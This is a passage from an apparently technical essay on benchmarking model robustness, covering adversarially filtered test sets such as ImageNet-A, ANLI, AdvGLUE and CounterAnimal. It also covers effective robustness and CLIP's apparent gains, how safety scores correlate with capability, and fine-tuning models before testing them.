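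Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of these classes, and the team estimates that people get about 90% on ImageNet-A. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17%. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, did about as badly. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that image classifiers have shared weaknesses. This seems right, since DenseNet would have scored far higher if its errors were independent of ResNet-50's. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also supports this conclusion. For each class, it measures the gap between a model's accuracy on images where misleading cues are strong and on images where they are weak. The average correlation between two models' gaps is 0.69.

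Differences between models on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret. DeiT-base, a Vision Transformer, scored 28.2%, 26 points more than ResNet-50. It may be more robust, or it may fail on other photographs, which the filter was not designed to keep. Scores on the unfiltered downloads would help distinguish these explanations, as would a second test filtered against DeiT.

ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier becomes less confident when it is shown an object from a class it was not trained on. Its creators took images from a larger version of ImageNet, removed those in the standard classes, and kept the ones that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a standard class. They then selected 2,000 of these by hand.

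ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O of the 525 classifiers covered in Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv's *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (2023). Galil and colleagues call the test "strongly biased" for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues' own figures, on a different measure, show less of a handicap. Their ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, about the same as random guessing, but DenseNet-121 scored slightly lower, at 16.1%.

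### Writing against BERT and RoBERTa

For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), people wrote inference items, saw immediately whether a model had answered them correctly, and had an incentive to write ones it got wrong. The target model was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each round, the designers trained the target on older inference data and any ANLI items already collected.

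Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, fine-tuned a range of models on the older MNLI and SNLI datasets and tested them on ANLI. About half of the models scored no better than chance on the first round, and most scored no better than chance on the other two. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the rounds written against it. This suggests that the writers had found items on which RoBERTa tends to pick a particular wrong answer, because items that were merely too hard would have left it at about 33%, like most of the other models. Phang and colleagues had fine-tuned their own copy of RoBERTa, so the disadvantage was not limited to the exact network the writers saw.

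AdvGLUE, released in 2021, replaces most of the human writers with attack programs. The attacks start from items in GLUE, a collection of English language tasks that includes MNLI, and search for altered wording that makes *surrogate models* fail. Surrogates stand in for the models that the test will later score, and here they were mostly fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Later models are all tested on the same altered sentences.

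A fixed set like this is cheap to use, but it underestimates how much damage an attacker could do to any other model. Let $C$ be the set of allowed changes to a sentence $x$ with correct answer $y$, and let $c_A$ be the change that the search found against surrogate A. For another model $f_B$,

$$P(f_B(c_A(x)) = y) \;\geq\; \min_{c \in C} P(f_B(c(x)) = y)$$

The left side is B's accuracy on the borrowed attack, and the right side is its accuracy under the change most damaging to B. The borrowed attack is only one of the changes an attacker could make, so B's accuracy on it is at least as high as its worst-case accuracy and may be much higher. A prompted language model that beats BERT on AdvGLUE may therefore be more robust, or it may score higher only because the attacks were designed for other models.

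The size of this advantage depends on how well attacks transfer between models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier findings that small pixel attacks computed on one image model mostly work only on models of the same family. They also cite findings that text items chosen because BERT failed on them didn't reliably make GPT-1 fail, although GPT-1 is a weaker model of a different design.

### Whether filtered tests rank models fairly

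ANLI had only two target models, which is too few to show how the choice of target affects a ranking. Phang and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment with filtering, using 18 language models that included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used each model in turn to filter four tests: MNLI, SNLI and two sets of commonsense multiple-choice questions.

They filtered with an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

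1. Fine-tune the filtering model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random subset of the training items.
3. For each test item, compute the share of these classifiers that predict the right answer.
4. Remove the items whose share reaches a set threshold, and repeat with what is left until a round removes few items.

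The remaining items are those whose answers are hard to predict from the filtering model's representation. Phang and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the 18 models on the full training data and scored it on every filtered test.

Stronger filtering models made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model had filtered it. The rankings also changed depending on which model did the filtering. On a test filtered with its own base model, a model usually ranked several places lower than on the full test, and never higher. This is the selection effect from the example with A and B, but milder because the version used for filtering and the version tested were fine-tuned separately.

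Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. On the hardest MNLI subsets, all the scores were between about 35% and 45%, where chance is 33%, so a few items could move a model several places. But noise doesn't explain why models fell so consistently on tests filtered with their own base model.

The filters also tended to keep items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and they agreed less on the items that stronger filters kept. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many are mislabelled, the test will mark correct answers as wrong.

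All 18 models were fine-tuned, and most were encoders like BERT. The experiment shows that filtering test examples with one model puts related models at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show how much a prompted language model would gain from being unrelated to the filter model.

### CounterAnimal, a test built against CLIP

The selection effect can also work against general-purpose models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers had mostly measured CLIP's robustness on tests designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal around a suspected weakness of CLIP, its reliance on *spurious features*. These are cues that usually accompany the right answer but aren't part of it, such as the snow behind a polar bear.

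The team collected 300 to 800 recent iNaturalist photographs of each ImageNet animal it considered, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. It then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The final dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

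| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the photographs) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 points |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
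| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

The CLIP model used to select the photographs has the largest drop in accuracy. Chance could have contributed a little to this. With groups of average size and a true accuracy of 80% on both backgrounds, sampling error alone would produce a gap of more than five percentage points for about 29% of animals. But the drop is much larger than that, and CLIP models that were trained on other data and not used in the selection also did considerably worse on the hard photographs.

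The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes ImageNet-trained models as more robust than CLIP, but the results support a narrower claim. The fairest comparison is between models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. Among these, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost five points more accuracy than the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, while CLIP trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered web collection, lost less than two points more than ConvNeXt-L. The ImageNet models also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of these animals, while CLIP had only the animals' names.

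Wang and colleagues chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them. They say they wanted a set biased towards CLIP's weaknesses, and that their procedure picks up the spurious features of whichever models the designer considers. If they had chosen photographs that an ImageNet classifier failed on, ImageNet classifiers would probably look worse.

A separate experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The team made a training set in which each of nine kinds of object usually appeared with a particular colour, and a test set in which that link didn't hold. Fine-tuning CLIP with its own image-and-caption training method gave no meaningful gain in robustness over ordinary fine-tuning with labels. This suggests that CLIP's training method doesn't protect it from spurious features, but it doesn't suggest that the method makes CLIP worse than an ImageNet classifier.

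### Whether backgrounds explain the gap

CounterAnimal compares groups of photographs that show different individual animals in different places, so the groups can differ in more than background. For example, a flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, while one photographed against water is probably standing.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) investigated what causes the errors. Their method divides an image into regions, stops CLIP from using each region in turn, and measures how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakens. If the regions that matter most lie mainly in the background, they count the error as caused by the background.

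They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds caused about 6% of the errors in the easy group and 7% in the hard group. By that count, they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. About 60% of all the errors were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in viewpoint, scale and pose.

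This method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. CLIP may focus mostly on the jaguar and still predict "cheetah" because of the grass around it, and the method would attribute that error to the animal rather than the background. COVAR, the replacement test by Agarwal and colleagues, also suggests that backgrounds matter. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 different backgrounds, and the same CLIP model's accuracy averaged 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Some of that drop may come from flaws in the edited images.

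In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead hid everything but the object, which improved accuracy on several tests of misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal. This suggests that backgrounds cause some of the errors, although one version of the method also crops the picture and enlarges the object, which may help by itself.

CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP models share some weaknesses that ImageNet classifiers have to a lesser degree. It is weaker evidence that those weaknesses involve backgrounds, and it can't show which kind of model is more robust overall. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses CounterAnimal's background labels for a purpose that doesn't depend on the ranking, which is to test methods for removing a chosen concept from a vision model's internal representation.

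### Reducing the bias

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, so that no single one suffers disproportionately. Whether this helps depends on the rule for keeping items. Add a model C to the example with A and B, also 80% accurate, and suppose that all three models' errors are independent:

| Items the designer keeps | Number kept | A's and C's scores | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
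| Those that both A and C get wrong | 40 | 0% | 80% |
| Those that A or C or both get wrong | 360 | 44% | 80% |

Both rules still favour B, which had no part in the filtering. The designer can avoid this by filtering with every model in the comparison and discarding only the items they all get right. The test then keeps all the errors each model made, so the ranking is the same as on the full set, but the gaps between scores are wider. This stops working when someone tests a new model, because it may fail on some of the discarded items without losing any points. Adding more filters doesn't fix the ambiguous labels either, because Phang and colleagues found the same pattern whichever model did the filtering.

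Galil and colleagues go further and build a separate test for each model. For every unfamiliar class $\bar y$, they measure how confident the model $f$ is, on average, when it wrongly assigns images of that class to a familiar one:

$$s(\bar y \mid f, \kappa) = \frac{1}{|c_{\text{est}}^{\bar y}|} \sum_{x \in c_{\text{est}}^{\bar y}} \kappa(x \mid f)$$

Here $c_{\text{est}}^{\bar y}$ is a sample of 150 images from the class and $\kappa$ is the model's confidence. The classes are sorted by this score into eleven levels of difficulty, and the model is then tested on other images from the same classes. Every model is tested on the classes that are hardest for it, so being unlike ResNet-50 gives no advantage. The drawback is that two models with the same test result may have passed quite different tests.

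A designer can also choose the changes without consulting any model's accuracy. ImageNet-C comes close, since its corruptions are the same for every image and every classifier. CounterAnimal could have compared common backgrounds with rare ones, using counts from a photo collection instead of CLIP's errors. But designers who know which changes tend to cause errors may still choose them, as LAION-C did deliberately. Unfiltered tests also tend to be easy, so the best models can get similar scores, which filtering is meant to spread out. The four best models in Phang and colleagues' study were within 0.6 points of each other on the full MNLI test.

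Regularly replacing a test's items helps with contamination and keeps the test difficult as models improve. The selection effect remains if the designers keep writing items against the current best model, because each round puts a different model at a disadvantage. ANLI's first round was designed to be hard for BERT and its second for RoBERTa, so a model's scores on the two rounds don't show a trend in its robustness.

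The easiest precaution is to also publish scores on the unfiltered items, and to exclude the filtering model and closely related models from any ranking on the filtered items.

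## Separating robustness from accuracy and training data

A small classifier and a general-purpose model rarely have the same accuracy on ordinary inputs, even on an unfiltered test. The model with higher ordinary accuracy usually also does better on changed inputs, so a model's higher accuracy on changed inputs may only mean that it is the better classifier in general. Comparing how much each model's accuracy drops doesn't remove the problem, because the size of the drop depends on the model's ordinary accuracy.

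In a hypothetical example, changing the inputs reduces the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 45% for each of four models. In that sense, none is more robust than another.

| Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.0% | 11.0 points | 63% |
| 60% | 45.2% | 14.8 points | 75% |
| 76% | 63.5% | 12.5 points | 84% |
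| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 points | 92% |

Ranked by drop in accuracy, the most accurate model comes first and the least accurate second. Ranking by retained accuracy gives the same order as ranking by clean accuracy. The drops of a fine-tuned classifier at 90% and a prompted model at 60% would differ by 8 points, even though the two are equally robust to the change.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness corrects for this. Taori and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

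1. Take a set of baseline models that had no special training for robustness, and measure each one's accuracy on the ordinary and the shifted test set.
2. Put the accuracies on the logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds.
3. Fit a straight line through the baseline models' points, with slope $w$ and intercept $b$.
4. Use the line to predict a new model's shifted accuracy, and subtract the prediction from its actual shifted accuracy.

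In symbols, the prediction for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$ is

$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w \cdot \operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

The logit scale keeps the line's predictions between 0% and 100%, whereas a straight line through raw accuracies would eventually go outside that range. A slope of 1 means that the shift multiplies every model's odds of being correct by the same factor. The four models in the table lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.6, so the shift multiplies their odds by $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55.

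Suppose a new model gets 76% on clean inputs and 70% on shifted ones. The logit of 0.76 is 1.153. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.553, which corresponds to a predicted shifted accuracy of 63.5%, so the model's effective robustness is +6.5 points. Another model gets 90% on clean inputs and 80% on shifted ones. Its shifted accuracy is higher, but the line predicts 83.2%, so its effective robustness is −3.2 points.

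A training method can raise a model's effective robustness by making it worse on clean inputs, which lowers its predicted accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the model's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. For example, on one set of video frames, the classifiers hardened against small pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but hardened versions of ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

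### The evidence for a line

A measure of effective robustness is only as reliable as the prediction it starts from. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet onward. On ImageNetV2, a shifted test set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the line accounted for practically all of the variation between models ($r^2$ = 1.00). The fit was also close for ObjectNet (0.95), which shows household objects in varied scenes, and looser for a set of video frames whose categories don't match ImageNet's well (0.83).

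Most of the models with special robustness training were on or near the line. Among accurate models, the main ones above it had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. Three of these gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points on average. But more data did not always put a model above the line. A different network trained on the same 300 million Google images as one of the three was slightly below it.

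The method failed on ImageNet-A, the test filtered with ResNet-50. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 all scored near chance, and scores rose steeply among stronger ones, so the points form a line that bends at ResNet-50. Because of the filtering, the baseline depends on whether a classifier is weaker or stronger than ResNet-50.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the evidence to more than 3,000 models, using a scale very similar to the logit. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, a line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. For classifiers of satellite images, tested on pictures from later years and scored on their worst region, a line accounted for 98.4%. Old methods such as random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size,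 its training time or the number of training images moved it along the same line.

That last finding makes small models useful even to researchers who mainly care about large ones. A baseline requires many models with a wide range of accuracies, which researchers can produce by training small networks on fractions of a dataset. Nobody can do this with frontier language models, so researchers have to fit a baseline for them to whatever models developers have released.

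Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy did not follow a single line. In one test, models had to detect tumours in patches of tissue, using slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with about 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also broke the pattern. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch followed one line and networks first trained on ImageNet followed another. A model's earlier training can therefore change which baseline applies to it, which matters a great deal for a model like CLIP.

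### CLIP's advantage over ImageNet classifiers

When CLIP appeared in 2021, it seemed to break the pattern. Early evaluations reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data, according to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024). In one comparison from that paper, a CLIP model built on the ResNet-101 network got 62.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the same network trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, CLIP got 68.0% and the ImageNet classifier 37.7%. CLIP's ImageNet-R score is far higher than a line fitted to ImageNet classifiers would predict from its ImageNet accuracy.

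Most of this gain disappears when CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on 15 million captioned images from LAION. Measured against ImageNet accuracy, these models averaged +6.0 points of effective robustness over four shifted test sets. The ones they then fine-tuned on ImageNet with standard methods averaged −1.3. Fine-tuning may have destroyed robustness that came from broad training, but it also brought the models' training data into line with the reference test, and Shi and colleagues show that this alone can change the result.

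Suppose two models each score 63.5% on a set of shifted photographs. One was trained on ImageNet and scores 76% on ImageNet's test set and 70% on a test set of web images. The other was trained on web images and scores 70% on ImageNet's test set and 76% on the web test set. If ImageNet is the reference, the line from the earlier example predicts 63.5% for the ImageNet model and 56.2% for the web model, so the web model appears to have 7.3 points of effective robustness. If the web test set is the reference and the line is the same, the ImageNet model appears to have the 7.3 points instead. A model scores lower on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted score on the shifted photographs and makes it look more robust.

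Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models when they compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

Their remedy is to use both reference tests at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on one and $y$ its accuracy on the other, the prediction becomes

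$$\beta(x, y) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

This is a plane instead of a line. In the invented case, a plane that weights the two references equally makes the same prediction for both models, so a mismatch no longer makes either model look more robust. Fitting a plane requires baseline models with many different combinations of $x$ and $y$, so Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. LAION and YFCC have captions but no class labels, so the team made test sets from them by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

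| Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only reference | Effective robustness, ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.1 points | 0.0 points |
| CLIP trained on 15 million LAION images | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, downloaded from the OpenCLIP project | +22.6 | +1.3 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| The same, with weights averaged before and after fine-tuning | +8.3 | +4.7 |

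The figures are averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The ImageNet models start below zero because Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline to all the models they had trained, including CLIP.

Little of CLIP's gain remains after accounting for both references. The plane also predicts much better than the line did. On ImageNet-R, the typical prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. The largest remaining gain is also on ImageNet-R, where the OpenCLIP models beat the prediction by 7.5 points. They fell slightly short of it on sketches and ObjectNet.

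The table also undermines the idea that fine-tuning on ImageNet destroys CLIP's robustness. With two references, ordinary fine-tuning leaves effective robustness about the same or slightly higher on average, with a gain of 7.5 points on sketches and a loss of 2.3 on ObjectNet. Averaging the weights looks better still, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that result because it is unclear what counts as an averaged model's training data.

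CLIP is still just as good at recognising drawings, but its accuracy there is about what one would expect given its accuracy on ImageNet and on web images. One could object that the web test presumably contains some drawings, so controlling for it removes part of the very ability in question. Shi and colleagues concede the related point that the shifted test sets may be less of a shift for web-trained models. So their result is best taken as an explanation of the gain, which comes from the training data and not from learning with captions. Their ImageNet group supports this, because it followed one trend on ImageNetV2 even though it included CLIP models that had learned from ImageNet photographs with captions such as "A photo of a goldfish".

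Someone choosing a model to sort drawings can pick CLIP for its accuracy under distribution shift without knowing what explains that accuracy. A researcher who wants to know whether CLIP's training method improves robustness needs the control, which requires knowing the training data. Shi and colleagues could apply it to CLIP models trained on public data, but not to OpenAI's original CLIP or most other general-purpose models in use, because their training data are private.

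### Natural, synthetic and adversarial changes

In a broader pilot study, Wang, Jia and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP on seven sets of natural shifts, three sets of synthetic changes (including ImageNet-C) and eleven kinds of attack. They compared each CLIP model with an ImageNet classifier of the same design and used ImageNet as the only reference.

CLIP was above the line on the natural shifts. On the synthetic changes and attacks, its accuracy averaged 11.8 points below that of the matching ImageNet classifiers, and Wang, Jia and colleagues conclude that it is less robust there. But the four matched CLIP models also scored 14 to 17 points lower on clean ImageNet photographs, so their lower ordinary accuracy may explain the whole shortfall. The paper itself calls the effective robustness of the two groups comparable on these tests.

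The exception is a test in which the team wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each photograph. CLIP fell 34.7 points behind on this test. It learned to match pictures with text, and it responds to the word "boathouse" written over a picture of an eagle much as it responds to a picture of a boathouse. Training a classifier on ImageNet labels does little to reward it for recognizing written words.

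Even CLIP's success on natural shifts is narrower than the average suggests. With ViT-B/16, the more accurate of the two Vision Transformers compared, CLIP had higher raw accuracy on only three of the seven natural test sets, and the ImageNet classifier was ahead on the other four. CLIP led by about 27 points on ImageNet-R, 10 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2 on ObjectNet. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist of drawings and other renditions, which are common in web data.

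### Tests with a line and misleading cues

A linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift may be a sign that the benchmark is flawed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that plain training, with no protection against spurious features, often gives the best accuracy under shift on popular benchmarks, even though models that rely on such features should fail when the features stop being reliable. They argue that the benchmarks are at fault, because their shifts leave the spurious features mostly reliable.

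An example that Stanford HAI uses in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* is a set of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose, to add some numbers, that 90% of the animals in the training photographs stand on their usual ground, and that in the shifted test only 10% do. Then:

- a classifier that looks only at the ground gets 90% on ordinary photographs and 10% on shifted ones;
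- one that looks only at the animal, and recognises 80% of them, gets 80% on both;
- one that goes by the ground half the time and by the animal the other half gets 85% and 45%.

Among these three classifiers, those with higher ordinary accuracy have lower shifted accuracy, so the line slopes down. If the shifted test had changed the camera but kept the cows on the grass, the classifier that relies on the ground would still have been the most accurate, and the line would slope up.

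*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, states the condition more generally. A shift can expose reliance on a cue if it reverses the link between the cue and the answer, or weakens it enough. A benchmark with a strong upward line doesn't contain such a shift, so it doesn't test for this kind of reliance. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that most of them had such a line.

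The lack of a positive correlation between accuracy on the two sets of data doesn't prove that a test targets misleading cues. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, so a designer has to check what changed between the two sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for events that broke a real-world correlation, such as a pandemic.

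Averaging can also produce an upward line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that searches a shifted test set for a subset where this trend fails. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets, sometimes more than half of the set, where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Such a search will find some of these subsets by chance, so the ones that form a recognisable group are the most convincing. MIT EECS reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that chest X-ray models with better overall diagnoses did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity and on those with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

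This limits effective robustness as a way to compare small and general-purpose models. It requires a test on which accuracy closely follows a linear trend with standard accuracy, and such a trend suggests that relying on misleading cues doesn't lower accuracy on that test. CLIP and an ImageNet classifier could have the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and differ widely in how much they rely on the background. To measure that difference, a designer has to deliberately break the link between background and label, and report accuracy separately for photographs with and without the usual cue.

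### Robustness scores that follow general capability

Ordinary ability also confounds language-model benchmarks, but it is spread over many tasks, so no single clean test set measures it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title is their word for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

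They first gave each model a capability score, which was a weighted combination of its results on 14 general benchmarks, such as school mathematics and commonsense questions. They chose the weights that captured the most variation between models, and the score accounted for 71% of the variation among 22 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

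| Robustness benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|
| AdvDemonstration | 0.75 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.68 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.58 |
| HarmBench | negative |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between general capability benchmarks in another version of the paper, which used a slightly different set of models. They count anything below 0.4 as low. AdvGLUE, which tests models on sentences that attack programs reworded to fool BERT and RoBERTa, therefore ranks chat models in about the same order as another capability test would.

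Ren and colleagues point out that the three benchmarks with high correlations are static, so every model faces the same stored attacks, whereas dynamic benchmarks, which search for attacks on the model under test, tend to have lower correlations. But the benchmarks also differ in what they score. AdvGLUE scores whether the model still gives the right answer, and HarmBench scores whether it resists requests for help with something harmful. A more capable model is more likely to know the right answer, but there is no obvious reason why it should refuse more often. Four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the difference in correlations comes from the type of attack or from what the benchmarks score.

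AdvGLUE can still be a good test for someone choosing a model despite a high correlation, because they want right answers regardless of how the model gets them. But the correlation means that a better AdvGLUE score is evidence that a new defence works only if an equally capable model without the defence scores lower. Researchers can train that comparison model when working with BERT-sized models.

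The correlation also depends on which models are included. For several of the benchmarks, it was higher among chat models than among base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Capability may therefore largely determine robustness scores in one group of models but have little effect on them in another.

### Fine-tuning every model before the test

All of these methods adjust the scores after the test, but one could instead make the models more alike beforehand. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of language models may outperform another simply because it has had more training on the tested task, and they propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

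Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 language models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, including MNLI and ANLI. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark for five passes over up to 50,000 training examples, at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation items. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, which they tested alongside the originals.

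Before fine-tuning, the benchmarks often ranked models differently. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, about 24% of model pairs were in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, with about 12% of pairs in opposite orders. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The benchmark with the lowest agreement before fine-tuning, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, went from 0.23 to 0.74.

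This is good evidence that unequal training distorts ordinary comparisons. Giving a fine-tuned BERT and a large language model the same training would also let a benchmark designer compare them on equal terms. But Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test sets, not how much accuracy the models lose when the inputs change, and there are reasons to be careful about applying the method to robustness.

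Fine-tuning changes what is measured. A model fine-tuned on MNLI can learn the telltale words in MNLI's hypotheses, as RoBERTa did, and then appear robust when someone deletes the nouns. The comparison would be fair, since every model would have the same chance to learn this shortcut, but the scores would still be misleading.

Rankings agreed more closely after fine-tuning. One underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models trained with more computing power scored higher on that factor. Someone picking a base model wants a single stable ranking. But someone building a robustness benchmark hopes to measure something other than general capability, and a procedure that makes every benchmark rank models in nearly the same order could hide it. It is not known whether the procedure would hide differences in how much models' scores drop on shifted inputs,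 but the same 1,464 models could help answer that.

The biggest drawback of fine-tuning models before testing them is that the test becomes less realistic. A firm that prompts a language model without fine-tuning it gets a score for a fine-tuned version it doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues say the score measures *potential*, what a model can achieve after adaptation, and recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. For a firm that does plan to fine-tune, potential is the right measure, provided that its training data resemble the benchmark's.

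Fine-tuning is also sometimes impractical, because many newer benchmarks come without training data and some commercial providers don't readily allow it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets around the lack of training data by training each model on one example and then applying reinforcement learning on the benchmark's remaining items, which also serve as the final test. On two sets of mathematics problems, this brought the rankings into much closer agreement, as fine-tuning had. The method still requires permission to change the model, and it makes the tested model just as different from the one users get.

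### Question-answering formats

Controlling for accuracy only works if both kinds of model can take the same test. Vision-language models take images and text together and reply in text, so designers often turn the task into questions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) adapted the approach of ImageNet-C to 11 such models. It altered images in 49 ways, most at three levels of severity, for 133 conditions in total. The models then answered multiple-choice questions from two existing benchmarks: MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has university-style questions with ten options each.

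An image classifier can't be tested on VLM-RobustBench because it can't process questions. Comparing its ImageNet-C score with a vision-language model's VLM-RobustBench score doesn't work either. Both benchmarks include corruptions such as fog and motion blur, but Saxena and colleagues set new severity levels for VLM-RobustBench. The classifier must also pick the right label from ImageNet's 1,000, while the vision-language model chooses from a short list. A program then has to extract that choice from the model's written reply, and it can make mistakes. The vision-language model can also often answer correctly without seeing the image.

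Saxena and colleagues measured this last effect by asking the same questions with the image removed. They call the difference *visual gain*:

$$\text{VG} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

Dividing the drop from a corruption by the visual gain gives the share of the image's benefit that the corruption destroyed. The smallest of their Qwen models shows how much this matters:

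| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy without the image | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Largest drop under any corruption | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Share of the visual gain lost | 55% | 104% |

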